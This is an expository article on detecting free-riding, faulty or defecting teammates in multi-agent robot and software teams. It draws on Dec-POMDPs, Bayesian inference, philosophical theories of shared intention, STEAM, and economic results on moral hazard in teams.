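# Detecting free-riding and defecting teammates with models of the self and the team

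## The problem: a teammate who does less than expected

Agents that work as a team, whether robots, computer programs or people, divide a job among themselves and rely on each other to do their parts. Any member may fail to do its part because it breaks, misunderstands the job, puts in less effort or works for somebody else. Often no supervisor watches everyone, so the teammates have to notice the problem themselves. Researchers in robotics, multi-agent planning, machine learning and game theory have all worked on this, and in most of their methods an agent compares what a teammate does with a model of what that teammate should be doing.

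Take an invented case. Four robots, A, B, C and D, carry boxes from a storeroom to a loading dock. Every box that reaches the dock earns one point, and each robot receives the team's whole total as its reward. In one hour A delivers 20 boxes, B delivers 19, C delivers 21 and D delivers 6. Robot A has passed D several times and found it standing in an aisle. At least five explanations fit:

- D is broken. One of its wheel motors has weakened, and it stops often to correct its course.
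- D holds a standby role. The plan keeps it free to take over if another robot fails, and it carries a box only now and then.
- D has a mistaken belief about the mission. A message told the team to move all the boxes, D missed it, and D still carries only the ones marked urgent.
- D is saving its own effort. It could carry 20 boxes, but it spares its battery and collects the same reward as the others.
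- D works for someone else. A competitor controls it and wants the loading to run late.

Most of these have close counterparts in the research. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) simulates small two-wheeled robots with several kinds of fault, including a motor that drives its wheel at half speed. It cites earlier findings that partly failed robots are particularly dangerous to a swarm because they keep taking part in the collective behaviour. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) describes a military simulation in which a mistaken belief caused the failure. A scout helicopter found the enemy and radioed two waiting attackers to join it, but one attacker never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely while the scout and the other attacker carried on with the mission. *Decentralized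 Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán) studies an adversary who takes over one agent of a trained team and chooses its actions.

### Terms

A *team* is a set of agents who share a commitment to a mission and rely on each other to carry it out. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* repeats an illustration by Cohen and Levesque, who developed a formal theory of joint intentions. Cars in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and signals but are not a team, whereas the drivers of a convoy cooperate to reach a common goal. Theories of joint commitment specify what those drivers owe each other. The *shared mission* is the outcome the team exists to bring about (here, boxes at the dock), written as a joint goal or a common reward.

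A *role* is one agent's part of the team's plan. STEAM, Tambe's software for building agent teams, lets a designer specify how roles combine. If a task needs C's part and either A's or B's, the task becomes unachievable if C fails, but A's failure alone matters little. Such alternatives allow for standby roles, in which a robot may do almost nothing for hours and still be following the plan exactly.

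An agent's *self-model* represents its own role, current plan, abilities, information and incentives. Its *team model* represents who belongs to the team, who has which role, and what each member believes and is doing. Robot A's self-model might include that A is a carrier and can move about 20 boxes an hour. Its team model might list B, C and D as carriers too. If the plan actually has D on standby, A's team model is mistaken and D has done nothing wrong. Such errors arise easily. STEAM agents, for example, have no shared memory, so each keeps its own copy of what the team is supposed to agree on, and the designer has to restrict how agents may change those copies to keep them consistent.

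*Deviation* is behaviour that departs from an agent's role, whatever the cause. *Free-riding* is sharing in the team's benefit while holding back effort one could give. *Defection* is knowingly acting against the shared mission, although game theorists use the word more broadly. An *impostor* is an agent that passes for a team member while pursuing a goal opposed to the team's.

On these definitions, a D on standby does not deviate at all. A broken D deviates but withholds nothing, because it can do no more, and a D that missed the message deviates in good faith. A D that spares its battery is free-riding, while one that works for a competitor is defecting and is also an impostor as long as the others take it for a teammate. The agent that observes and judges, here robot A, is the *monitor*. If A judges a loyal D to be a free-rider or a defector, it makes a *false accusation*.

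### The formal setting

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it, a Dec-POMDP for $m$ agents has these parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states, which for the robots would cover the positions of robots and boxes, the battery levels and the condition of the motors;
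- a set of actions for each agent, such as driving, lifting, putting down and waiting;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$, so that the next state depends on what all the agents do together;
- a set $\Omega^i$ of observations for each agent $i$, and probabilities $O(o^1, \ldots, o^m \mid a^1, \ldots, a^m, s')$ for what the agents observe after they act;
- one reward function $R(s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$ for the whole team.

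Each agent follows a local policy $\delta^i$, which maps its observations so far, $o^i_1, \ldots, o^i_t$, to its next action. The task is to find the combination of local policies that gives the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The agents in this model can observe very little about each other. They all receive the same reward, and each is aware only of that reward and its own observations, according to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014). *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) notes that they also cannot explicitly share information in the basic version. A designer who wants the agents to communicate has to add messages, for instance as further actions and observations.

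Good behaviour is also hard to compute. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the planning problem with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. A single agent that sees the full state can plan in polynomial time. A monitor can therefore seldom work out D's best possible behaviour and judge D against it. It needs another standard, such as a plan the team has agreed on or a record of how D normally behaves.

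The five explanations enter the model in different places.

| Explanation | Term | What differs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| D is broken | Deviation, neither free-riding nor defection | The state includes a weak motor, so "drive" moves D less far |
| D is on standby | No deviation | D's policy in the team's plan prescribes waiting |
| D has a mistaken belief | Deviation, neither free-riding nor defection | D's observation history lacks the message |
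| D saves effort | Free-riding | D maximises $R$ minus its own cost of effort |
| D works for someone else | Defection, by an impostor | D maximises something opposed to $R$ |

Strictly, the last two rows do not fit inside a Dec-POMDP, because the definition gives every agent the same reward. To describe a free-rider or a defector, we have to suppose that the team believes it is in a Dec-POMDP but is wrong about one member. Kazari and colleagues study an extreme case, in which the adversary's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed.

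### What the monitor sees

Robot A can observe some of D's actions, the messages D sends, and the team's output. It cannot observe D's plan, beliefs or goals, which is where the five explanations mostly differ.

The monitor's main evidence is the other agent's actions. Kazari and colleagues define a detector as a function that takes the monitor's own observations and the other agent's actions and returns 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. This definition assumes that A can see what D does, which a Dec-POMDP alone does not guarantee. Actions still leave the cause of abnormal behavior uncertain, because an adversary may command an agent directly or feed it false observations that cause it to act wrongly, and teammates perceive both attacks only through what the agent does.

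The difficulty is much the same without an adversary. *Plan recognition* means inferring which plan an agent is executing from its observable actions, but those actions can fit more than one plan. In Kaminka and Tambe's simulation, an observer who saw a helicopter land could not tell whether it was waiting for the scout, as planned, or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. Similar ambiguity arises even when no plans are involved. In an example from O'Keeffe and colleagues, a robot that lost its sensors and got stuck against a wall looks the same as one whose motors died near a wall.

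One proposal is to combine outside observation with the robot's estimate of its own state, and to treat a mismatch between the two as the sign of a fault. This suits a broken robot, whose reports may be wrong but are not meant to deceive. But a robot that is saving its battery can report a weak motor. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) discusses a foraging team in which one robot sits idle while two others get in each other's way. This could result from bad task allocation among healthy robots, a false report by the idle robot that it was busy elsewhere, or a communication breakdown between the other two.

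The team's output is the easiest thing to measure and the least specific. If D had kept pace at 20 boxes, the total would have been 80 instead of 66, but the total alone doesn't show who caused the shortfall. Output can also be low when nobody deviates. When the scout in the helicopter simulation never located the enemy, all three pilots kept waiting or searching as agreed, and the mission stalled although the teamwork was intact.

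### Weighing the explanations

What A can do is ask how well each explanation predicts what it has seen. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and its odds form suits a contest between rival explanations. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) treats this ratio as a measure of how much better the first hypothesis predicts the evidence than the second. For a positive result on a yes-or-no test, the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

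Suppose motors fail often and robots seldom shirk, so A starts with odds of 1 to 9 that D is saving effort rather than broken. (These numbers are invented too.) A then learns that D delivered six boxes. A broken robot and a lazy one are about equally likely to deliver so few in an hour, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the low count that raised the alarm leaves the odds at 1 to 9. Next A sees D drive to its charger at full speed. A robot saving effort would do this with probability 0.6, say, and one with a weak motor with probability 0.1, because the fault comes and goes. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 2 to 3. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability that D is saving effort would have risen from 10% to 40%.

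There are other explanations besides these two. A healthy robot on standby also drives to its charger at full speed, so seeing D do this barely changes the odds between standby and shirking. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the odds form, shows how to compare many hypotheses at once by listing their prior odds and multiplying each entry by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. With all five explanations on the list, A is less likely to conclude that D is shirking just because D's motor works.

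### Has someone deviated, who is it, and why?

Engineers who monitor machines have long split this kind of problem into separate questions. *Federated fault diagnosis method for collaborative self-diagnosis and cross-robot peer diagnosis* credits Gertler with dividing monitoring into fault detection, fault isolation and fault diagnosis, which correspond roughly to asking whether a teammate is doing less than expected, which teammate it is, and why.

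Whether someone has deviated depends on the standard and on how much variation the monitor tolerates. B delivered one box fewer than A, and nobody would call that a deviation. Khalastchi and Kalech give the example of aircraft in formation, where small drifts are normal and alarms about them would usually be false. A large movement may also be innocent if the formation is changing shape as planned. A monitor can detect a problem while understanding very little about it. In another of Kaminka and Tambe's cases, an attacker's sensor failed, and the attacker missed its landing point and flew on towards the enemy. People watching the simulation saw at once that something was wrong but didn't know what had happened.

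The delivery counts alone don't show who deviated, since B may have been blocking D's aisle all hour. The monitor itself may even have deviated. Kaminka and Tambe consider the attacker that flew on. It sees its teammate land, infers that the two are following different plans, and has to consider that it may be the one that missed the landing point. A monitor without a self-model could not consider this.

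*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automated methods identify the agent responsible when a team of language-model agents fails, and the step where the decisive error occurred. It used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced the reasoning models it tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, so these figures are a poor guide to present ability. They do show that a log of what every agent did may not be enough to tell which one caused a failure.

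Why D deviated matters because each cause needs a different remedy. A weak motor needs repair, and a missed message needs repeating. A free-rider may work harder under a different reward, a defector must be removed, and a robot on standby should be left alone. O'Keeffe and colleagues observe that earlier fault-tolerant swarms that attempted recovery had only one remedy, which was to remove the faulty robot completely. Removing D would deprive the team of its reserve if D was on standby, and of a sound robot if D only needed to hear the message again.

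## What an agent must represent: its role, its team and the mission

Robot A can complain that D isn't doing its part only if D has a part to do. Two robots from different firms could work the same aisles all day and avoid each other's paths without having any obligations to each other, yet someone watching from above might well take them for a team.

### Acting together or side by side

The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference with a case that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. People sitting in a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In another version, dancers make the same movements while performing a piece set in that park. Only the dancers act together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend. Each person in the first version intends "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer intends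 this too, but only because of a further intention, "we are performing this part of the piece". Searle thought that such a *we-intention* is a basic kind of intention that can't be built out of ordinary individual ones.

The case matters to a monitor because a dancer who stops halfway spoils the piece, whereas a picnicker who does the same lets nobody down.

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had analyzed we-intentions in simpler terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), they held that a member we-intends a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes the others will do theirs, and believes that the members mutually believe the action to be possible. Searle replied with the example of a class of business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each sets out to get rich, believing that this is his part in helping humanity.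 They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions but don't cooperate. Tuomela later denied that he had meant to reduce we-intentions to individual ones. He also distinguished attitudes a person holds privately (the "I-mode") from those she holds as a group member (the "we-mode").

Michael Bratman explains shared intention using ordinary individual intentions and conditions on how they connect. You and I share an intention to paint a house if we each intend that we paint it, we each intend that we do so because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. If I plan to paint the whole house green and you plan to paint it purple, we don't yet share the intention. We may have different reasons for painting, as rival politicians do when they pass a law together. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008)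 covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Many robot teams have a leader, so his account fits them only loosely.

Searle's view allows a person to have a we-intention alone. I may think that we are pushing your stalled car when you are only leaning on it to stretch your calves. Robot A could make the same mistake about D if D belonged to another firm. In another example from the debate, two people walk together. If my part is only to keep a certain pace, I can intend to do it and also intend to trip you. Similarly, an impostor could deliver its 20 boxes an hour and still block B's aisle, so a useful description of D's role must cover how D treats its teammates as well as how much it carries.

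### Does membership create obligations?

Margaret Gilbert argues that acting together creates obligations. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he is obliged to notice and adjust. On her account, people enter a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness, and they can end it only if everyone agrees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* extends the right of rebuke to cases where a partner doesn't share the spoils fairly, which comes close to a complaint about free-riding.

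Bratman accepts that obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. When they do exist, he explains them by the moral principle that we should live up to expectations we have deliberately created. In his counterexample, a pillager and a plunderer raid a village. The plunderer slacks off in his search for loot, and the pillager has no right to demand that he search harder, because the raid is wrong, but they are still raiding the village together. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have an obligation, of a special, non-moral kind, and that even someone whose partners forced him to join would have it. Many philosophers find this too strong, especially the rule that nobody may leave without everyone's consent. Abraham Roth suggests that a participant might have the authority to drop the shared intention alone when circumstances change, and that the others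 should then go along unless they think he has made a mistake.

The disagreement affects what A may conclude when D fails to do what A expected. If A only predicted that D would carry 20 boxes, the failure shows that the prediction was wrong, but if D owed the team 20 boxes, D may be at fault. Philosophers also disagree about what teammates must think of each other. Bratman, Tuomela and Miller require them to know what the others are doing, Facundo Alonso requires only that they rely on each other, and Gilbert requires them to expect each other's contributions as something owed. Designers of artificial teams can avoid part of the dispute by writing the obligations into the agents' programs.

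### The joint persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1991) argued in *Teamwork* that agents gain from joining a team, despite the overhead, because each can share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. The underlying theory centers on the *joint persistent goal* and starts from the idea, stated in *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), that a team must be aware of the status of the group effort and care about it.

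Let $\Theta$ be the team, $p$ the completion of the team's task and $q$ a condition that makes the task worth doing. For the robots, $p$ might be "all the boxes are at the dock" and $q$ "the ship sails tonight". In Tambe's restatement, the team has the joint persistent goal $\mathrm{JPG}(\Theta, p, q)$ if and only if:

1. All members mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
2. All members mutually know that they want $p$ to become true eventually.
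3. All members mutually believe that each of them holds $p$ as a *weak goal*, and that this will remain so until they mutually know that $p$ is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

A belief is mutual when everyone holds it, everyone believes that everyone holds it, and so on. A member holds $p$ as a weak goal if it believes that $p$ is false and wants it to become true, which is the ordinary way to have a goal. It also holds $p$ as a weak goal if it has privately discovered that $p$ is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and is committed to making this discovery a mutual belief of the team.

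The weak goal requires an agent to tell the others, and whether it tries to do so shows whether it has kept its commitment. Suppose D concludes that the ramp to the dock has collapsed. D no longer has to carry boxes, but it breaks its commitment if it stops without trying to let A, B and C know. If it radios them and stops, it has kept its commitment even if it is mistaken about the ramp, because the duty to tell them depends on what D believes. In Tambe's helicopter simulation, a company commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Breaking off may have been right, but under a joint persistent goal the commander would have had to tell the others first.

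Agents also need to enter the commitment properly. One agent sends a request, each of the others confirms or refuses, and the joint goal forms only if all confirm. An agent whose message didn't get through must send it again. Before accusing D of breaking a commitment, A can therefore check whether D ever confirmed.

The test has limits. D may have tried to report the ramp with a dead radio. The theory requires a commitment to create mutual belief, so a failed attempt is not a breach, but A hears nothing whether or not D tried. D also has no need to report the ramp if everyone saw it collapse.

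A free-rider can pass the test as it stands. If D free-rides to save its battery, it still wants the boxes to reach the dock, because it collects the reward, and it hasn't concluded that the mission is over. To catch D, A needs to know that D was supposed to carry some of the boxes itself. A team with an impostor never had a joint persistent goal, although its loyal members think it did. The definition requires every member to believe that every member holds the goal, and the impostor knows that it doesn't hold the goal itself.

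### SharedPlans and STEAM

A shared goal doesn't settle who does what, and members who all want the same outcome can choose methods that cancel each other out. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of *SharedPlans* deals with this by adding a recipe, meaning a set of steps that together amount to the group's action. In a full SharedPlan:

- the members mutually believe that each intends that the group perform the action;
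- they mutually believe in the same recipe;
- for every step, some individual or subgroup has a plan to carry it out;
- the other members believe that this plan exists, though they may not know its details, and they intend that whoever has the step should be able to do it.

The last condition gives A duties towards D. If A intends that D be able to carry its boxes, A should clear an obstacle from D's aisle or tell D about it. This theory also describes free-riding better than a joint goal alone, because if D wants the boxes moved but has no plan to move its own share, it fails the condition on steps.

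Most teams have only a partial SharedPlan, with some steps still open. If a step is unassigned, the members intend that somebody should do it, and one of them may volunteer or persuade another. If a box is left behind because nobody was assigned to collect it, the plan is at fault, and a monitor shouldn't count the box against D.

The theories also explain communication differently. A joint persistent goal includes a duty to report that a task is over. In SharedPlans, an agent has to infer that it should send the message. For example, it intends that the team load the truck next and sees that the team can't start until everyone knows the storeroom is empty, so it tells them. This takes more computation, but it also covers information unrelated to the end of a task, such as which door the truck is at.

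Tambe's STEAM is built from joint intentions, arranged in a hierarchy like that of a SharedPlan. The whole team forms a joint intention for the mission, subteams form joint intentions for their parts, and individuals form ordinary intentions for theirs. An agent only has to work out whether a teammate intends to do its step, or can't or won't, and doesn't have to follow the teammate's detailed plan. Sometimes this is easy, as when a helicopter is shot down. But in simulated soccer, which Tambe also used, an agent has to infer from a teammate's run whether it is going forward to receive a pass. Kaminka and Tambe's monitoring system builds on STEAM to make such inferences.

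When a failed role makes the team's task unachievable, the STEAM agents start a joint repair. They look for a member that can take over the role, rule out any agent that caused the failure or already has a critical job, and announce the substitution to everyone. They don't need to know whether the agent that failed was broken or unwilling. The substitution is enough to get the boxes moving again, but it doesn't settle what to do about D.

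STEAM also limits how much the agents talk, because messages cost time and can give away a position to an enemy. An agent reports that a task has ended only if

$$\tau \, C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost to the team if they stop at different times, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Say that $\tau$ is 0.1 and a message costs 2 points. D should report the collapsed ramp if confusion about it would cost the team 50 points, since 0.1 × 50 = 5. It should keep quiet about an empty shelf if the confusion would cost only 5 points. (STEAM itself used rough values of low, medium and high.) Tambe's pilots accordingly said nothing about passing a waypoint in clear weather but did report enemy tanks.

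This complicates the test based on silence, because A has to judge whether D had anything to report that was worth a message. A weak motor usually is. STEAM has a separate kind of message for a threat to the joint intention, and an agent that fails in its own role sends one. If D knows its motor is weak and its radio works, A should have heard from D.

### What the two models have to contain

An agent can fill in part of its team model from its self-model. To estimate what its teammates know, a STEAM agent assumes that they have the same sensors as it does, so teammates in the same place see what it sees. It also guesses their commitments from its own recent history. If it has just finished a task jointly with the whole team and only one task can come next, it assumes that the others are committed to that one. These guesses are sometimes wrong. If an agent starts a task and then receives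 messages showing that the team has not yet agreed on it, the agent stops and goes through the agreement process.

The table below lists the items that the theories require and shows what goes wrong when A lacks each one. The situations are invented and independent of each other.

| Model | What A lacks | What is really happening | A's wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Its own role | The plan gives A the left-hand shelves, but A has been emptying D's shelves too | D is idle for no reason |
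| Self | Its own current plan | The team has switched to urgent boxes only, and A is still moving everything | D has abandoned most of the job |
| Self | Its own abilities | A's camera can't see the far door, where D unloads | D has delivered 6 boxes, when it has delivered 20 |
| Self | The limits of its information | A was out of radio range when D reported a breakdown | D quit without telling anyone |
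| Self | Its own incentives | Any robot, A included, could spare its battery and still collect the team reward, and D is doing so | D must be broken, since no robot would hold back |
| Team | Who belongs | D works for a firm that shares the storeroom | D is free-riding |
| Team | Who has which role | D is on standby | D is free-riding |
| Team | How roles depend on each other | D carries boxes that B takes down from the high shelves, and B has taken down six | D is slow |
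| Team | Who has committed to what | D never confirmed the request to join the job | D has broken its commitment |
| Team | What teammates believe | D missed the message about moving all the boxes | D is ignoring the plan on purpose |
| Team | What teammates are doing | D is holding up a shelf that would otherwise fall | D is resting |
| Mission | What would end it | The order was for one truck, and the truck is full | D stopped early |
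| Mission | What else a member works for | D's owners have lent it to the returns desk for most of the hour | D is holding back effort |

Nearly all of these gaps lead A to accuse a loyal robot, or one that was never in the team. The exception is the row on incentives, where A excuses a real free-rider. If A never considers what it could gain by shirking, it has no reason to suspect that a teammate might gain the same.

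### Members with more than one loyalty

The situation in the table's last row is common. People belong to families, departments and firms at once, and software agents working on the same job may serve different users. A member can also contribute to a project without caring about its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on shared agency gives the example of a graduate student whose rocket research is funded to help win the space race, but who thinks only about her career and her mortgage.

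Researchers at the University of Waterloo put such mixed loyalties into a reward function. In their first model, which Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, describe, the members of a team simply split their rewards equally. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then let agents care about several groups at once. An agent's *credo* is a list of weights that add up to 1, and agent $i$ learns to maximise

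$$R_i^{\mathrm{cr}} = \psi_i \, IR_i + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}_i} \phi_i^{T} \, TR_i^{T} + \omega_i \, SR_i.$$

Here $IR_i$ is the agent's own reward, $TR_i^{T}$ is its reward from team $T$, $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the set of teams it belongs to, and $SR_i$ is its reward from the whole system. The weights $\psi_i$, $\phi_i^T$ and $\omega_i$ are the importance it gives to its own, team and system rewards, respectively. In the experiments, every agent had exactly one team, and the team and system rewards were averages over the members.

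We can use this formula to describe a partly selfish D. Suppose carrying one more box adds 1 point to the team's reward but uses battery that D values at 0.4 points. If D's weights on itself ($\psi$) and the team ($\phi$) sum to 1, it carries the box as long as $\phi > 0.4\psi$, or $\psi$ is below about 0.71. A D that cares equally about itself and the team therefore works as hard as one that cares only about the team.

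One set of experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents meet, and each can pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. An agent that cares only about itself never pays. For an agent that shares everything with its team, paying gains it $(b-c)/2$ when the other agent is a teammate and loses it $c$ when the other is a stranger. If it meets teammates with probability $\nu$ and can't tell in advance whom it will meet, paying is worthwhile when

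$$\nu \ge \frac{2c}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is one third. Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents in five teams, with a one-in-five chance of meeting a teammate, which is below the threshold and so favours defection. Agents that cared only about themselves learned to defect against everyone. Agents that cared only about their team could see which team the other agent came from during training and, unsurprisingly, learned to cooperate with teammates. But almost all of them also learned to cooperate with strangers. The researchers suspect that the steady rewards from teammates taught the agents a general habit of cooperating. This habit depended on the size of the benefit, since in the earlier experiments, with 30 agents in five teams, agents cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else when the benefit was only 2.

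In the other game, Cleanup, six agents live between an orchard and a river. They earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would do best by picking apples while others clean. The agents formed three teams of two, and the researchers ran each credo eight times. This table gives the mean reward per episode for four of the credos, with the division of labour from a typical run.

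| Weight on self, team, system | Division of labour | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Four cleaners, two pickers | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | Two cleaners, four pickers | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | Two cleaners, four pickers | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | Four main pickers, fewer than two full-time cleaners | 249.8 |

Agents that cared only about themselves did worse than agents with any other credo tested, but agents that cared only about the whole system also fell well short of the best. Too many settled into cleaning, because each cleaner received a share of the apples anyway and had little reason to pick them. When agents gave a small weight to their own reward, two more of them took up picking and the total rose by about a third. The researchers think that when many agents share a reward, each has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. So a member with some selfish interest isn't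 necessarily a bad teammate. The experiments don't show what happens when one selfish agent joins a loyal team, though, because all the agents in a run had the same credo.

In Cleanup, too, a judgment of free-riding depends heavily on the team model. In the runs with the highest rewards, four of the six agents did little cleaning, and a monitor that counted only cleaning would have wrongly flagged all four. With weights of 0.4 on self and 0.6 on the team, however, one agent did free-ride, neglecting the river to pick apples and relying on another agent's cleaning. A case from the 2022 experiments is harder to judge. Two teams each supplied a cleaner and a picker, while both members of the third team picked apples. Radke and colleagues describe the third team as free-riding on the other two, though neither member withheld anything from the other.

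## What counts as free-riding and what counts as defection

We can call the third team's two apple-pickers free-riders only if we know what they gained by picking and what everyone else lost as a result. The simplest case has four members and one kind of effort.

### The incentive to withhold effort

Suppose four members share their team's output equally, and each unit of effort adds 2 to that output but takes 1 from the member who contributes it. The contributor gets back only 0.5, so withholding the unit leaves that member 0.5 better off. The other three lose 0.5 each, and the team as a whole loses 1, because it gives up 2 of output to save 1 of effort. Each member ends up with 2 − 1 = 1 if all four contribute a unit, and with 0 if none do.

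In general, if a unit costs $c$ and yields $b$ for a team of $n$, a selfish member withholds it when $c > b/n$, but the team benefits from it whenever $c < b$. The gap between these thresholds widens as the team grows. With the numbers above, a member of a pair gets back exactly the 1 it spent and gains nothing by shirking, but a member of a team of three gets back only $2/3$ and so gains by shirking.

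How the team distributes its reward also matters. In the storeroom, each robot receives the whole total, so one more box earns D a full point, which is more than the 0.4 points of battery it uses. If the four robots split that point equally, D would get only 0.25 and would leave the box on the shelf. Before A can guess whether D has a reason to shirk, A needs to know how D is rewarded and how much D values its battery.

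### Why no division of the output solves the problem

A team could also divide its output unequally, or fine some members when output is low and give the fines to the rest. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that if pay depends only on the team's output and total pay equals that output, no such rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own effort alone.

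The four-member example shows why. Output is 8 if everyone contributes one unit and 6 if one member withholds theirs. Withholding saves a member 1, so to deter it, the team must cut that member's pay by at least 1. But output is 6 whichever member withholds, so the team has to cut all four members' pay by at least 1 each, or at least 4 in total. It has only 2 less to hand out, so it can't cut pay by 4 and still distribute everything it produces.

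A pair could just prevent free-riding here, since a cut of 2 is enough to deter both members. Holmstrom's theorem applies to pairs too, because it assumes that effort varies smoothly. At the efficient level, the burden of the last bit of effort equals the output it adds. A member who lowers output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore saves about $\varepsilon$ in effort, so deterring all $n$ members requires a total pay cut of about $n\varepsilon$, even though output has fallen by only $\varepsilon$.

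Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the theorem, also gives a shortcut. Let $x$ be the output, $a_i$ member $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost of that effort and $s_i(x)$ the member's pay. Efficiency requires

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i),$$

but a selfish member chooses its effort so that

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

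Both can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so each member's pay must rise by one point for every point of output. If the members' pay adds up to the output, these slopes add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 in a team of two or more. The shortcut assumes that pay varies smoothly with output, and Border uses the longer argument about $\varepsilon$ to cover rules with sudden jumps. The theorem doesn't apply to the storeroom because its robots receive four times the output between them. This is possible because a designer can copy a score to every robot, whereas business partners can't each receive all the profits.

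Another solution is to pay the members less than they produce. Suppose each gets 1.5 if output reaches 8 and nothing otherwise. If the others work, a member nets 0.5 by working and 0 by shirking. The members receive 6 in total, and the other 2 must go to an outsider or be wasted. Holmstrom saw this as a role for a principal, who runs a pay scheme that doesn't balance the budget, and suggested that it gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships. But the scheme is harsh on loyal members, because if D's motor fails, A, B and C lose their pay as well. The team can also still collapse, since a member has no reason to work when the other three are idle.

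Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that this kind of scheme doesn't generally work for members who dislike risk, but that a rule that pays out the whole output can sometimes lead them to put in efficient effort. The rule of this kind that works most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, so nobody has to find out who shirked. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that when an employer sees only the joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones.

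A monitor that sees only the output faces the same obstacle as the designer of a pay rule, though the output sometimes narrows the possibilities. If each member can contribute at most one unit, an output of 4 means that two members withheld theirs, but it doesn't show which two. If only D can enter the cold store and only frozen boxes are missing, a list of the boxes that arrived points to D.

### Defection as gain at the group's expense

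In game theory, a player usually defects by raising its own payoff at the group's expense. A formal version compares the player's action with a *reference profile* $s$, which lists what every player is supposed to do. Player $i$'s action $a$ is a defection against $s$ if

$$P_i(a, s_{-i}) > P_i(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(a, s_{-i}) < \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(s).$$

Here $P_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, $s_{-i}$ is what the others do under the reference profile, and $\alpha_j$ is a non-negative weight for how much player $j$ counts. When a member withholds a unit of effort, they gain 0.5 and the group loses 1, so free-riding is a defection in this sense. Defection can also mean knowingly acting against the shared mission. This is different from free-riding, since a free-rider may still want the mission to succeed.

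The table compares the two definitions on five invented cases, with all weights equal to 1.

| What the member does | Own payoff | Group's payoff | Defection by payoffs? | Knowingly against the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D withholds a unit of effort | +0.5 | −1 | Yes | No |
| D blocks B, who then can't contribute a unit | −0.5 | −1 | No | Yes |
| D stops loading a truck that one more box would break | +2 | +5 | No | No |
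| C keeps a cheating D away from the charger | −1 | −3 | No | No |
| D stays out of an aisle too narrow for four robots | +1 | +1 | No | No |

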